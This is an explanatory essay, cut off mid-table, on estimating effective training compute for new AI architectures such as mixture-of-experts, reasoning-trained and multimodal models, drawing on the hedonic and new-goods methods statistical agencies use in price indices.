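# Hedonic adjustment for new model architectures in effective-compute estimates

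## What is effective compute, and why do new architectures lack a place on its scale?

Effective compute measures the size of an AI training run, adjusted for improvements in method. It is the amount of computation developers would have needed to reach the same capability with the methods of an earlier base period. Researchers use it to separate two causes of progress in AI, larger training runs and better techniques. It also matters to any government that wants to limit the capability of new models by limiting the computation used to train them, because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling.

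Measuring effective compute depends on comparing a new way of training with an old one. That comparison is hard for several recent kinds of model because nobody built anything like them in the base period.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A good estimate for a language model requires only its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that it processes during training.

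The simplest case is a dense transformer, a version of the standard language-model design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set out the arithmetic. In the forward pass the model makes its prediction, at a cost of about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Together they come to 6, which gives the usual formula:

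C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The formula's figure is about 6% lower, mainly because it leaves out part of the compute used to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

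A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed that the developer achieved. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is a plausible length for a run of this size. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree and differ by at most a factor of two. Raw training compute can therefore be estimated fairly reliably, and most of the uncertainty in effective compute comes from elsewhere.

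For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula counts only the active parameters, which are those that process a given token. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose a hypothetical model has 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 40 billion × 10 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give a figure ten times too high.

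Compute is harder to count when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of existing models. Erben and colleagues ask whether ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined in this way, should count as 10^26 FLOP or 10^25. They recommend counting only the largest component, but concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

### From training compute to effective compute

The link between the raw count and the effective one is the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which training compute would have to rise, without an innovation, to match the result obtained with it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

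1. Train a model with compute C and without the innovation, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and with the innovation, and measure its (higher) performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach the higher performance without the innovation.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In a newsletter post on software progress, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain.

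The post explains the idea with a graph that plots capability on the vertical axis against training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Models built with base-period methods lie on a rising line. Models built with a better method lie on a second line to the left, because they reach each level of capability with less compute. If the lines are parallel, the horizontal distance between them is the same at every level of capability. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, that constant distance represents a constant ratio of compute, which is the compute-equivalent gain.

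Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using a method with a fourfold gain. The model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, because training it with the old method would have taken four times as many operations. On the graph, this is the compute at which the base-period line reaches the same height as the new method's line at 10^25.

Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses the same arithmetic. In its example, a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency give a ninefold "effective scaleup".

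One difficulty with the graph is that the gain depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues looked at InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions from human examples and preferences. They put the gain above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on some other language tests, but found no gain on many more. Any single figure for this innovation is therefore an average over the tests someone chose to include.

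The lines may not be parallel either. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older type of network. The transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. One multiplier cannot describe a scale-dependent gain like this. They write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), meaning that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so the shape of the function at the scale of today's largest runs is an extrapolation.

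Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the choice of base period. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' gain over dense transformers stays at about 2, a figure taken from the literature, while their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Only scale changes across the series. A regulator who used an LSTM-era base period and took the 63% for a yearly improvement in methods would keep tightening the rules even though the methods had not improved.

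A simpler approach makes the gain depend on the calendar alone. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, choose a reference year Y₀ and let "effective" parameters and "effective" data grow exponentially from that year on:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date, and α′ and β′ are rates of progress estimated from data. Since training compute, C, is about 6ND, effective compute is C × exp((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀)). The multiplier is one in the reference year, Y₀. Every model published on the same day gets the same multiplier, whatever its design and whoever trained it. The Epoch AI post, by one of the researchers behind the formula, calls the assumption of equal software quality across laboratories "clearly false". The formula is of little help in placing a new architecture because it has no term for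 architecture.

### Why a cap on training needs this scale

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and check one another's compliance. A limit set at a fixed number of FLOP becomes looser as training methods improve. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, chosen because base-period models trained with more compute seemed too dangerous. Once methods with a fourfold efficiency gain are available, a run just under the limit yields a model that would earlier have needed almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which the limit was meant to prevent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise predicts that new architectures and training techniques will soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Barnett adds that as such models require less compute, they become easier to train on small clusters of chips that nobody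 monitors. He cites estimates of the yearly fall in required compute that range from threefold to sixtyfold.

The remedy is to set the limit in effective compute and convert it to raw FLOP for each method. With a limit of 10^25 effective FLOP and an estimated gain of 4, a developer may use 2.5 × 10^24 raw FLOP. The conversion depends on an accurate estimate of the gain. If the true gain is 8, a run of that size uses 2 × 10^25 effective FLOP, twice the limit.

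Some compute thresholds don't need the adjustment. Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best for picking out the ten to twenty most advanced models of the day for scrutiny, and for that purpose they recommend raising the threshold as training runs grow. They also point out that society may adapt to a capability that once seemed risky. Effective compute is necessary when the aim is to hold capability at a fixed level, as it is with a cap.

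A cap also has to apply before training starts. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, it is prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy has been deleted. The regulator therefore needs to estimate effective compute from what the developer can declare beforehand, such as the design, the amount of data and the planned compute, rather than test the trained model and read the figure off the graph. Past models offer some guide for a dense transformer much like its predecessors, but three kinds of model have no such predecessors in the base period.

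### Models without a base-period counterpart

For mixture-of-experts models, the missing piece is a parameter count that means the same thing as it did before. Ho and colleagues start from an equation that predicts the loss of a dense transformer, meaning its error in predicting text, from N and D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants. In a dense model, N measures both the work done on each token and the total size of the network. The invented model above has 40 billion parameters by the first measure and 400 billion by the second. Using 40 billion in the equation leaves out nine-tenths of the network and probably makes the predicted loss too high. Using 400 billion assumes the model uses all of its parameters on every token, and probably makes the prediction too low. We cannot tell from base-period data which number to use, or what mixture of the two, because they are always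 equal in dense models. The conversion from FLOP to effective compute is therefore uncertain, even though the FLOP count is not in doubt.

A reasoning-trained model is first trained on text, which is called pre-training, and then trained further to produce long chains of working before it answers. The second stage usually uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), in which the model generates many attempts and learns from those that succeed. The model therefore has no single training input. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training. The compute from the two stages can be added together, but there is no reason to expect a FLOP of pre-training to add as much capability as a FLOP of reinforcement learning.

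The capability of a reasoning-trained model also varies with how long its user lets it work on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) observes that a threshold that accounted for this would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. Such a model therefore has no obvious horizontal position or single height on the two-line graph.

The lack of a unit for gains made after pre-training has already caused trouble. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, called for a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met this condition if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, judged by automated tests in areas of risk, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements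 in months because it had no metric for their effect.

New modalities, such as images, audio and video, pose a different problem because they lack shared tasks on which to compare new models with old ones. Counting the compute is manageable. Erben and colleagues would add up all the training that updates the final model, with a lower rate of 4 FLOP instead of 6 for parameters that the developer keeps frozen. Comparing performance is harder. Ho and colleagues could compare language models from 2012 to 2023 because researchers had tested them on the same few collections of text for years. But a text model from the base period has no score on a test of video generation, and a video generator has none on predicting the next word of an encyclopaedia article, so there is no data for estimating how much base-period compute would have matched the new model. One model can present all three problems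 at once.

### The parallel with price indices

Statisticians who measure inflation also face this difficulty, which economists call the new-goods problem. A price index tracks what the same goods cost at two dates, so it has trouble with a product that had no price at the earlier date. OpenAI compared compute to money in an analysis of data up to 2019. The company found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, and suggested adjusting compute from different years as one would adjust dollars for inflation.

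In the same analysis, OpenAI warned that when a capability first appears, better algorithms may have reduced the resources it requires from a totally infeasible level to a merely high one. The base-period compute needed to match a model with such a capability may be so large that no finite estimate means much, just as no sum of money would have bought a smartphone in 1950.

Statistical agencies use hedonic regression for products that change quickly, such as computers. It relates a product's price to its measurable characteristics, which lets the agencies separate changes in price from changes in quality. In a version for AI, training compute would replace price, and design features such as the number of experts or the share of active parameters would replace processor speed and memory. The question is whether such a regression could place a new architecture on the base-period scale accurately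 enough for a regulator to enforce a cap with it.

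## How do statistical agencies price products that did not exist before?

Statistical agencies mostly deal with a new product by waiting until they have two prices for it. Their standard tool is the matched-model comparison, which follows only items present in both periods. *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the American consumer and producer price indices, describes the basic step as dividing an item's current price by its price in an earlier period. The index is a weighted average of these ratios over many items. As long as the items stay the same, changes in quality do not affect the average.

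### What a matched-model comparison misses

Consider an invented market with three computers that differ only in memory, measured in gigabytes (GB).

| Computer | Memory | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 GB | $500 | $490 | −2% |
| B | 16 GB | $800 | $784 | −2% |
| C | 32 GB | not on sale | $800 | unknown |

A matched-model comparison uses A and B and shows a fall of 2%. In year 2, a buyer with $800 gets twice as much memory as in year 1, but the comparison misses this improvement because it came with computer C, which has no price in year 1. If C stays on sale, later comparisons will include its price changes but never the doubling of memory at its launch.

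How much of the improvement a matched-model index misses depends on the prices of the older models. If the maker of B had cut its price sharply to compete with C, the index would have captured much of the improvement. It captures very little when sellers keep old list prices unchanged until they withdraw the product.

Products that leave the market cause a related error. They tend to be the ones whose prices were falling, so an index of the surviving products understates the fall. Pakes (2003) measured the size of this error for personal computers in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indices with an Application to PCs*. His hedonic index fell steeply every year, while the matched-model indices showed, on average, no fall.

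Statistical agencies often have to price a new item that replaces one they were tracking. A National Academies report on the consumer price index cites an estimate from 1995 data that about 4% of price quotations each month involved a replacement item, or about 30% over a year. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Bureau of Labor Statistics handles these replacements. If an analyst judges the new item comparable to the old one, the whole difference in price counts as inflation or deflation. If not, the difference is left out of the index, which treats all of it as a difference in quality. The analyst estimates the value of the change in quality in only a limited number of cases.

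Suppose B disappears after year 1 and C replaces it at the same price, $800. An analyst who treats the two as comparable records no change in price. One who treats them as non-comparable ignores the pair and assumes B's price moved with those of similar items, so it fell 2%, as A's did. Neither method adjusts for C's extra memory.

### Two ways to use characteristics

Hedonic regression fills the gap with information about what the products are. The simpler version is the time-dummy method, which pools the prices from both periods in one equation:

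log p = a + (z₁ × b₁ + z₂ × b₂ + …) + d + error

Here p is a product's price, the z's are its characteristics, and the b's are coefficients that the regression estimates. The period effect, d, is zero for products priced in the first period and takes one estimated value for all products priced in the second. If d is −0.10, prices fell by about 10% for products with the same characteristics.

The only characteristic in the invented market is memory, measured in doublings above 8 GB, so A has a value of 0, B has 1 and C has 2. Fitting the equation to the five prices in the table gives b = 0.29 and d = −0.08. Each doubling of memory is therefore associated with a price about 34% higher, and prices at constant memory fell by about 8%, four times the fall in the matched-model index.

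The weak point is using the same memory coefficient for both years. In year 1, a computer with twice the memory cost 60% more. In year 2, a line fitted through all three computers gives a premium of about 28%. The pooled estimate of 34% fits neither year well. Ehrlich and colleagues consider this a limitation of the time-dummy method, along with the fact that it ignores any characteristic missing from the data.

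Hedonic imputation avoids the shared coefficient by fitting a separate regression to each period. To find out what C would have cost in year 1, we use only the prices from year 1:

1. Fit a line to A and B. With natural logarithms it is log p = 6.215 + 0.470 × doublings.
2. Put in C's two doublings, which gives log p = 7.155, or a price of $1,280.
3. Divide C's actual price in year 2 by this imputed price. The result is 800 / 1,280 = 0.625, a fall of 37.5%.
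4. Average this with the falls of 2% for A and B. If buyers in year 2 spend equal amounts on the three computers, the average in logarithms is a fall of about 16%.

The same five prices have now given falls of 2%, 8% and 16%, depending on the method. A real regression would use hundreds of computers and several characteristics, so the two hedonic methods would usually give closer results. Their results would still diverge whenever the premium for an important characteristic was changing quickly.

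The Bureau of Labor Statistics mostly uses regressions in a more limited way. When one item replaces another, the bureau adds the estimated value of the improvement to the old item's price and then makes an ordinary matched comparison. For B and C, it would add $480 for the extra memory to B's $800 price and compare the $1,280 total with C's price.

Unrecorded characteristics are a problem for every version of the hedonic method. A computer may cost more than others with the same memory and speed because it is better made. Ehrlich and colleagues allow for this with a two-step method from Erickson and Pakes (2011). They first regress price levels on characteristics and keep the residual, which is how much more or less each product costs than the regression predicts. Then they regress the change in price on the characteristics and that residual. An entirely new product has no earlier residual,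 so they set the average residual for new products to zero. Two other ways of filling in the missing residual gave almost the same index. For memory cards, the index fell 20.1% a year under all three.

Their data also show that price changes are much harder to predict than price levels. Across five groups of consumer goods, the regressions explained 62% to 72% of the variation in price levels but only 13% to 50% of the variation in price changes. These errors are tolerable in an index because they partly cancel out when averaged across products, but they don't cancel out in an estimate of one product's missing price.

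### The record on computers

For more than two decades, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, assumed that computer prices were fixed, even as computers became far cheaper for what they could do. In December 1985 it introduced a computer price index that went back to 1969, but it kept the fixed-price assumption for earlier years. The index used hedonic regressions from a joint project with IBM that related a processor's price mainly to its speed and memory capacity.

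Berndt and Griliches (1993) extended the method to microcomputers, using characteristics such as clock speed, memory and hard-disk storage. They also used the regressions to predict a model's price before it came on the market and after it left, as in the imputation above. Studies of microcomputer prices in the 1980s, most of them hedonic, found that inflation-adjusted prices fell by roughly 20% to 30% a year.

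A sequel by Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport (1995), *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, used separate regressions for desktops and portables. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 32% a year for desktops and 24% for portables, and the coefficients of the two regressions differed. A price equation fitted to desktops would therefore have given the wrong price for a portable with the same memory and speed. Coefficients estimated for an established kind of product may likewise be wrong for a new one.

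The Bureau of Labor Statistics used hedonic regressions for personal computers in the consumer price index from January 1998 to September 2003. Its fact sheet *How BLS Measures Price Change for Personal Computers and Peripheral Equipment* (2008) calls the effort successful and worthwhile, but reports two difficulties. The agency judged the estimated value of chip speed unreliable and never applied it, although faster chips were one of the main ways computers were improving. Components also changed so quickly that the agency wanted a source of values it could update more easily.

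The agency switched to what it calls attribute cost adjustment. Analysts updated a database of 250 to 300 prices for processors, memory and other parts every month, and valued an improvement at the price of the better part. This method replaces a statistical estimate with an observed price, but it works only for improvements that are sold as separate parts. The agency had also changed how it chose machines. From 2000, its price collectors switched to a newer computer every six months, even if the old one was still on sale, to keep outdated models out of the index.

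According to a list it revised in August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses cost-based adjustments for computers and cars, hedonic adjustments for televisions, phones, large kitchen appliances and many kinds of clothing, and hedonic imputation for wireless phone service. It makes no quality adjustment for software and most other items, including nearly all food. Ehrlich and colleagues put the share of goods with hedonic adjustment at about 7.5%. Even in those categories, the bureau does not adjust for some improvements. On its page about telephone hardware, it says it would directly compare the prices of two smartphones that differ in wireless charging speed.

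Clock speed was a fair guide to what a microprocessor could do until the mid-2000s, when manufacturers began to rely on putting several processing cores on each chip. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018) measured quality with scores on performance tests instead. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), which applies hedonic methods to the price of AI services, their study found that the official matched-model index understated the fall in chip prices once the list prices of existing chips stopped changing much after launch. A performance score can capture an improvement from a design feature that no earlier chip had, but it requires a test that runs on both old and new chips, and researchers can't test a new chip until it has been built.

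A hedonic index can fall more slowly than a matched-model index. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, studied clothing on Amazon from 2013 to 2017. Their hedonic index fell by about 1% a year and their matched-model index by about 3%. They suggest that part of the gap comes from chain drift, the small errors that accumulate when statisticians multiply many short-term price changes together. So the direction of the bias in a matched-model index depends on the market and on how statisticians link the index's periods.

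### What a coefficient means

Rosen (1974) explained what a hedonic regression measures. In a competitive market, sellers offer products with many different mixes of characteristics, and each buyer picks one. The regression traces the resulting schedule of prices. At any point on it, the price of a little more memory equals both what the buyer of that particular machine would pay for it and what it would cost that machine's maker to add it. Other buyers may value memory much more or less, and other makers may have different costs, so a coefficient of 0.47 on memory does not in general measure the value of memory to buyers or the cost of installing it.

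Pakes dropped the assumption of perfect competition. When a few firms sell differentiated products, each price includes a mark-up that depends on how close the rival products are. The only seller of a very fast computer can charge a large premium for speed. When two competitors arrive, the premium shrinks, even though the cost of providing speed and buyers' taste for it have not changed. Because the coefficients mix cost, demand and mark-ups, they can change sharply from one year to the next, and even a characteristic that buyers like can have a negative coefficient. Pakes therefore insists on a new regression for every period, and this instability is the main theoretical objection to the time-dummy method.

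A price index can still use the regression, because the index needs only a good prediction of what a machine with given characteristics would have sold for. A regression can supply that regardless of what its coefficients represent. It may not correctly predict how the price would change if one maker added memory to one machine, because machines with more memory may also have other features that raise the price. This distinction matters for training compute, since a regulator wants to know how a particular design choice changes the compute a model needs.

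### New combinations and new characteristics

Computer C was new only because it had more of something that earlier computers also had. Ehrlich and colleagues found that most new consumer products are like this. In their five product groups, about 6% to 14% of products each quarter were new to the data or had returned after an absence, but new characteristics were far rarer. From 2014 to 2018, memory cards and boys' jeans gained essentially no new characteristics, and headphones and coffee makers gained them at a rate below 0.1%. New memory cards were larger and faster than old ones, but the regression already included size and speed.

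Imputation works best when the new product lies within the range of the old ones. A 12 GB computer would fall between A and B, so their year-1 prices would give some evidence of its price. At 32 GB, C lies beyond both, and its imputed price of $1,280 assumes that a second doubling of memory would have raised the price by 60%, as the first did. If the second doubling had raised the price by only 30%, C would have cost $1,040 in year 1, and its price would have fallen by 23% instead of 37.5%.

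Ehrlich and colleagues checked how much such extrapolation mattered for memory cards by leaving out every new card whose size or speed lay outside the range of existing cards. This removed about half of the new cards and a quarter of their sales, but the index still fell by 20.1% a year. The result is encouraging, though new cards make up a small part of all spending in any one quarter, so even a large error in their imputed prices would not move the index much.

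A product with a new characteristic is harder to price. Suppose C is also the first computer with a touchscreen. A regression on year-1 prices has no coefficient for touchscreens, because no computer had one that year. We can still impute a year-1 price for a 32 GB computer without a touchscreen, but not for C itself.

The time-dummy method includes C in its pooled data, but C does not affect the estimated price change once we add a touchscreen term to the earlier equation. The new coefficient absorbs everything distinctive about C, so the regression fits C's price exactly and the period effect depends only on A and B. The estimate is a 2% fall, the same as the matched-model result. Someone running this regression might not notice the problem, because the software would still print a table of coefficients. If A and B had also left the market by year 2, the regression could not separate the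 effect of touchscreens from the effect of time.

Ehrlich and colleagues accept this limit. Their preferred hedonic index approximates the true change in the cost of living only if products come and go but their characteristics do not. Pakes showed that a weaker result holds even when new characteristics appear. Estimating what last year's products would cost at this year's prices gives an upper limit on the rise in the cost of living. This requires no earlier price for a touchscreen, but it does not measure how much buyers gain from touchscreens.

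### The price at which nobody would buy

Economists have an older answer to the new-goods problem that does not rely on product characteristics. Hicks (1940) proposed treating a new product as if it had been on sale in the earlier period at its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it. Its launch then counts as an ordinary fall in price, from the reservation price to the price in the shops.

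The reservation price is hard to find because we have to follow the demand curve up to the point where sales reach zero. Suppose a new cereal sells for $4 a box, and near this price a 1% increase reduces sales by 2%. If the demand curve is a straight line, sales reach zero at $6. If a 1% increase instead reduces sales by 2% at every price, sales never reach zero, and the cereal has no finite reservation price. The two curves are almost identical near $4, where all the sales data are, so the choice between them is largely an assumption.

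Hausman published the best-known estimate in 1997. He used supermarket data to estimate the demand for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal that General Mills introduced in 1989, and found a reservation price about twice the actual price. He calculated that the cereal part of the consumer price index might be about 25% too high because it neglected new brands. The figure fell to about 20% when he accounted for General Mills being able to charge more for its other cereals after the launch.

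These are large numbers for a new flavour of an existing cereal, and economists disputed them. Timothy Bresnahan objected to how Hausman identified the demand curve. Hausman used prices in other cities to separate the effect of price on sales from the effect of sales on price, reasoning that prices in different cities move together because of shared costs. Bresnahan pointed out that a national advertising campaign would raise demand in every city at once, and the method would then treat a change in demand as a change in cost. Critics also doubted the estimated demand at prices far above any that shoppers had faced. If buyers regarded the new cereal as a close substitute for several old ones, they would give it up after a small price rise, and the reservation price would be much lower than Hausman thought.

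The Bureau of Labor Statistics has not adopted the approach for cereal, which is on its list of items with no quality adjustment.

### Measuring the service itself

Nordhaus, also in 1997, studied the price of artificial light without using characteristics or demand curves. A candle and a light bulb have few characteristics in common, but both produce light, which is measured in lumens. He therefore calculated the cost of a thousand lumen-hours from wood fires, oil lamps, candles, gas and electric bulbs. Where he could find no figures for an old technology, he took his own measurements, in one case by lighting a Roman oil lamp and using a light meter.

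William Nordhaus concluded that conventional price indices had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Indices that tracked the price of candles, and later of electricity, did not capture the gain each time people switched to a new source of light.

The method needs a unit that means the same thing for the old and new products and covers most of what people want from them. Lumens do this fairly well for lamps, although they leave out smoke, fire risk and the trouble of trimming a wick. Telephones and letters share no such unit. In AI, the closest equivalent to the lumen would be a capability scale, which gives each model a single number based on many tests.

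### Hedonic and demand-based indices compared

Estimating a demand curve for every new product, as Hausman did for one, is impractical for an agency that tracks thousands of them. Feenstra (1994) found a shortcut. He assumed that buyers switch between any two products in a group equally readily, at a rate given by one number, the elasticity of substitution σ. A new product's benefit to buyers then follows from how much they spend on it, and the correction to the logarithm of a matched-model index is:

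log(λ₂ / λ₁) / (σ − 1)

λ₂ is the share of current spending that goes to products that were already on sale in the earlier period, and λ₁ is the share of earlier spending that went to products still on sale now. Suppose that new products take 10% of spending and that the products they replaced had 5%. Then λ₂ is 0.90 and λ₁ is 0.95. With σ = 6 the correction lowers the index by 1.1%, and with σ = 3 by 2.7%. New products are worth more when buyers have no close substitute for them.

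Redding and Weinstein (2020) extended the approach to allow for changing tastes. In their CES Unified Price Index (CUPI), they infer a product's appeal from its price and its share of sales.

Ehrlich and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2026) calculated all of these indices from the same US sales records. The table gives the price level at the end of 2018, with the end of 2014 set to 1.

| Product group | Matched-model | Hedonic | Feenstra | CUPI |
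|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory cards | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Coffee makers | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Headphones | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Boys' jeans | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Work footwear | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The hedonic index fell faster than the matched-model index in every product group. The gap ranged from 0.4 percentage points a year for work footwear to 3.2 for memory cards. The hedonic index changed little when the researchers left out an important characteristic, such as the size of a memory card, because the residuals in their two-step method contained much of the same information. Leaving it out had a much larger effect in a standard regression on price levels.

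The CUPI showed the price of boys' jeans falling 82% in four years, which is hard to believe. Ehrlich and colleagues trace such results to products that sell in tiny amounts. Clearance jeans are cheap, but few people buy them because the shop has only a few pairs left. In the index formula, those low sales count as a lack of appeal. Excluding the products with the smallest sales raises the index, but the researchers found no cut-off at which it became stable, and the effect of a given cut-off varied by product group. They recommend the hedonic index, with the Feenstra index as a check.

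That recommendation is based on goods whose characteristics hardly changed over the period, so it supports imputation for new combinations of known characteristics but offers little guidance on products with new ones. The Feenstra index can handle any new characteristic, such as a touchscreen, because it uses spending rather than product characteristics. It works only where buyers choose between old and new products in the same market, so that their spending shows how much they prefer the new ones.

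## What would a hedonic regression for training compute look like?

In a hedonic regression for training runs, compute replaces price because it is what a developer spends to obtain a model. The choice of characteristics is less obvious. Buyers pay more for a computer with more memory because memory is useful to them, but users value a model for its capability rather than its number of experts. Experts are one way of producing that capability. The regression can therefore use either capability or the design features themselves as the characteristics.

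Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use either regression in a cap on training, so the idea is borrowed from economics. The closest suggestion is in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the study by Erben and colleagues. It describes a hypothetical standard measure of effective compute, built on a basket of benchmarks, as the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but for now it advises regulators not to use effective compute at all. Erben and colleagues discuss three ways to update a threshold, none of which involves a regression on design features: tying it to the largest known training runs, reviewing it at fixed intervals, or leaving it to a standing expert body.

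### Compute as the price of capability

The first possibility, which we can call the price version, is:

log10(compute) = c + m × capability + period effect

Here c is a constant, and m is the extra compute, in powers of ten, that goes with one more point of capability. The period effect is zero in the base period and becomes negative as methods improve. Zhu uses an equation of this form for AI services, with the list price per token in place of compute.

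We place a new model on the base-period scale by entering its capability in the equation and setting the period effect to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that base-period models score 100 points at 10^25 FLOP and that each additional point requires 10^0.1 (about 1.26) times as much compute. A new mixture-of-experts model, also trained with 10^25 FLOP, scores 103. Reaching that score with base-period methods would have taken 10^25.3 FLOP, or about 2 × 10^25, so the new model's effective compute is about twice its training compute.

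This calculation doesn't refer to experts, so it would work the same way for a reasoning-trained model or a design nobody has thought of yet, as long as it can be scored on the tests. Performance scores for computer chips have the same advantage over clock speeds.

Erben and colleagues suggest a related calculation for checking what developers report. A regulator could test a model that reportedly fell well below the threshold and estimate from its scores how much compute it probably took. However, the regulator couldn't tell whether a high estimate reflected hidden compute or a better method. A developer with a fourfold efficiency gain who truthfully reports 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to have used 10^25. That would be a false alarm under a limit on raw compute, but 10^25 would be the correct figure under a limit on effective compute.

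The price version needs the trained model's score, so its estimate comes too late for a cap. The 2024 paper gives this delay as one reason for preferring raw compute. In Erben and colleagues' timeline, a developer typically knows the architecture, the amount of data and a rough parameter count one to three months before training, and has a final configuration a few days to two weeks before. A regulator who must approve a run in advance therefore needs an equation that uses the design as its input.

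### Design features as characteristics

The design version puts capability on the left and gives each design feature its own coefficient:

capability = a + k × log10(compute) + g × characteristics + period effect

The coefficient k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Each characteristic has its own coefficient g, the number of points it adds at constant compute. A characteristic can be a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the model contains experts, or a quantity, such as the ratio of total to active parameters.

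This equation predicts a score, which we then have to convert into compute:

1. With compute C, a new design worth g points scores a + k × log10(C) + g.
2. With compute C′, a base-period design scores a + k × log10(C′).
3. The two scores are equal when log10(C′) = log10(C) + g/k.
4. The base-period design therefore needs C′ = C × 10^(g/k).

The design's compute-equivalent gain is 10^(g/k). On the graph in Epoch AI's post, a line g points above the base-period line is also g/k powers of ten to its left. If methods in general have improved since the base period, with a period effect of d points, the full multiplier is 10^((g + d)/k).

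Suppose, for illustration, that a new design adds 3 points and a tenfold increase in compute adds 10. The design then multiplies effective compute by 10^0.3, or about 2. If a tenfold increase adds only 5 points, the multiplier is 10^0.6, or about 4, because gaining the same 3 points through compute alone would take more of it. Under a limit of 10^25 effective FLOP, the developer could use about 5 × 10^24 raw FLOP in the first case and 2.5 × 10^24 in the second. An error in k therefore matters as much as an error in g, even though k doesn't depend on the new design.

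When the characteristic is a quantity, the equation can also cover designs that nobody has trained. Suppose each doubling of the ratio of total to active parameters adds 1 point. A model with 320 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, has a ratio of 8, which is three doublings and therefore 3 points. A planned model with a ratio of 16 would get 4 points and, with k = 10, a gain of about 2.5. This is like imputing the missing price of a computer with more memory than any before it, and it carries the same risk, since the fourth doubling may add less than the first three.

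The closest existing work is by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into one capability scale and related it to training compute with the equation:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

They estimated k from families of models that share the same data and methods and differ only in the scale of training. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units on average. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1.05 units. The remaining term, b, is the part of a model's score that its compute doesn't explain, including the effects of architecture, data and everything else the developer did well or badly. Ho and colleagues track how b rises over time but don't divide it among design features. The design version would split b into a part for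 each characteristic, a part for the period and an unexplained remainder.

### Reversing the regression

The price version and the design version look like the same equation rearranged. If every model lay exactly on a line, they would be, and m would equal 1/k. In practice models scatter around the line, and a least-squares regression then gives a different line depending on which variable is on the left. As long as both regressions include the same other variables, the product k × m equals the square of the partial correlation between capability and log compute. (The partial correlation is the one that remains after allowing for those other variables.)

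Suppose the regression with capability on the left gives k = 10 and the partial correlation is 0.8, again an invented figure. Then k × m is 0.8², or 0.64, so m is 0.064 powers of ten per point. Inverting m gives 15.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. A 3-point advantage now corresponds to a factor of 10^(3/15.6), or about 1.6, compared with 2 before, although the models and their scores are the same in both calculations.

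| Estimate of k | Points per tenfold compute | Gain from a 3-point design | Raw FLOP allowed under a limit of 10^25 effective FLOP |
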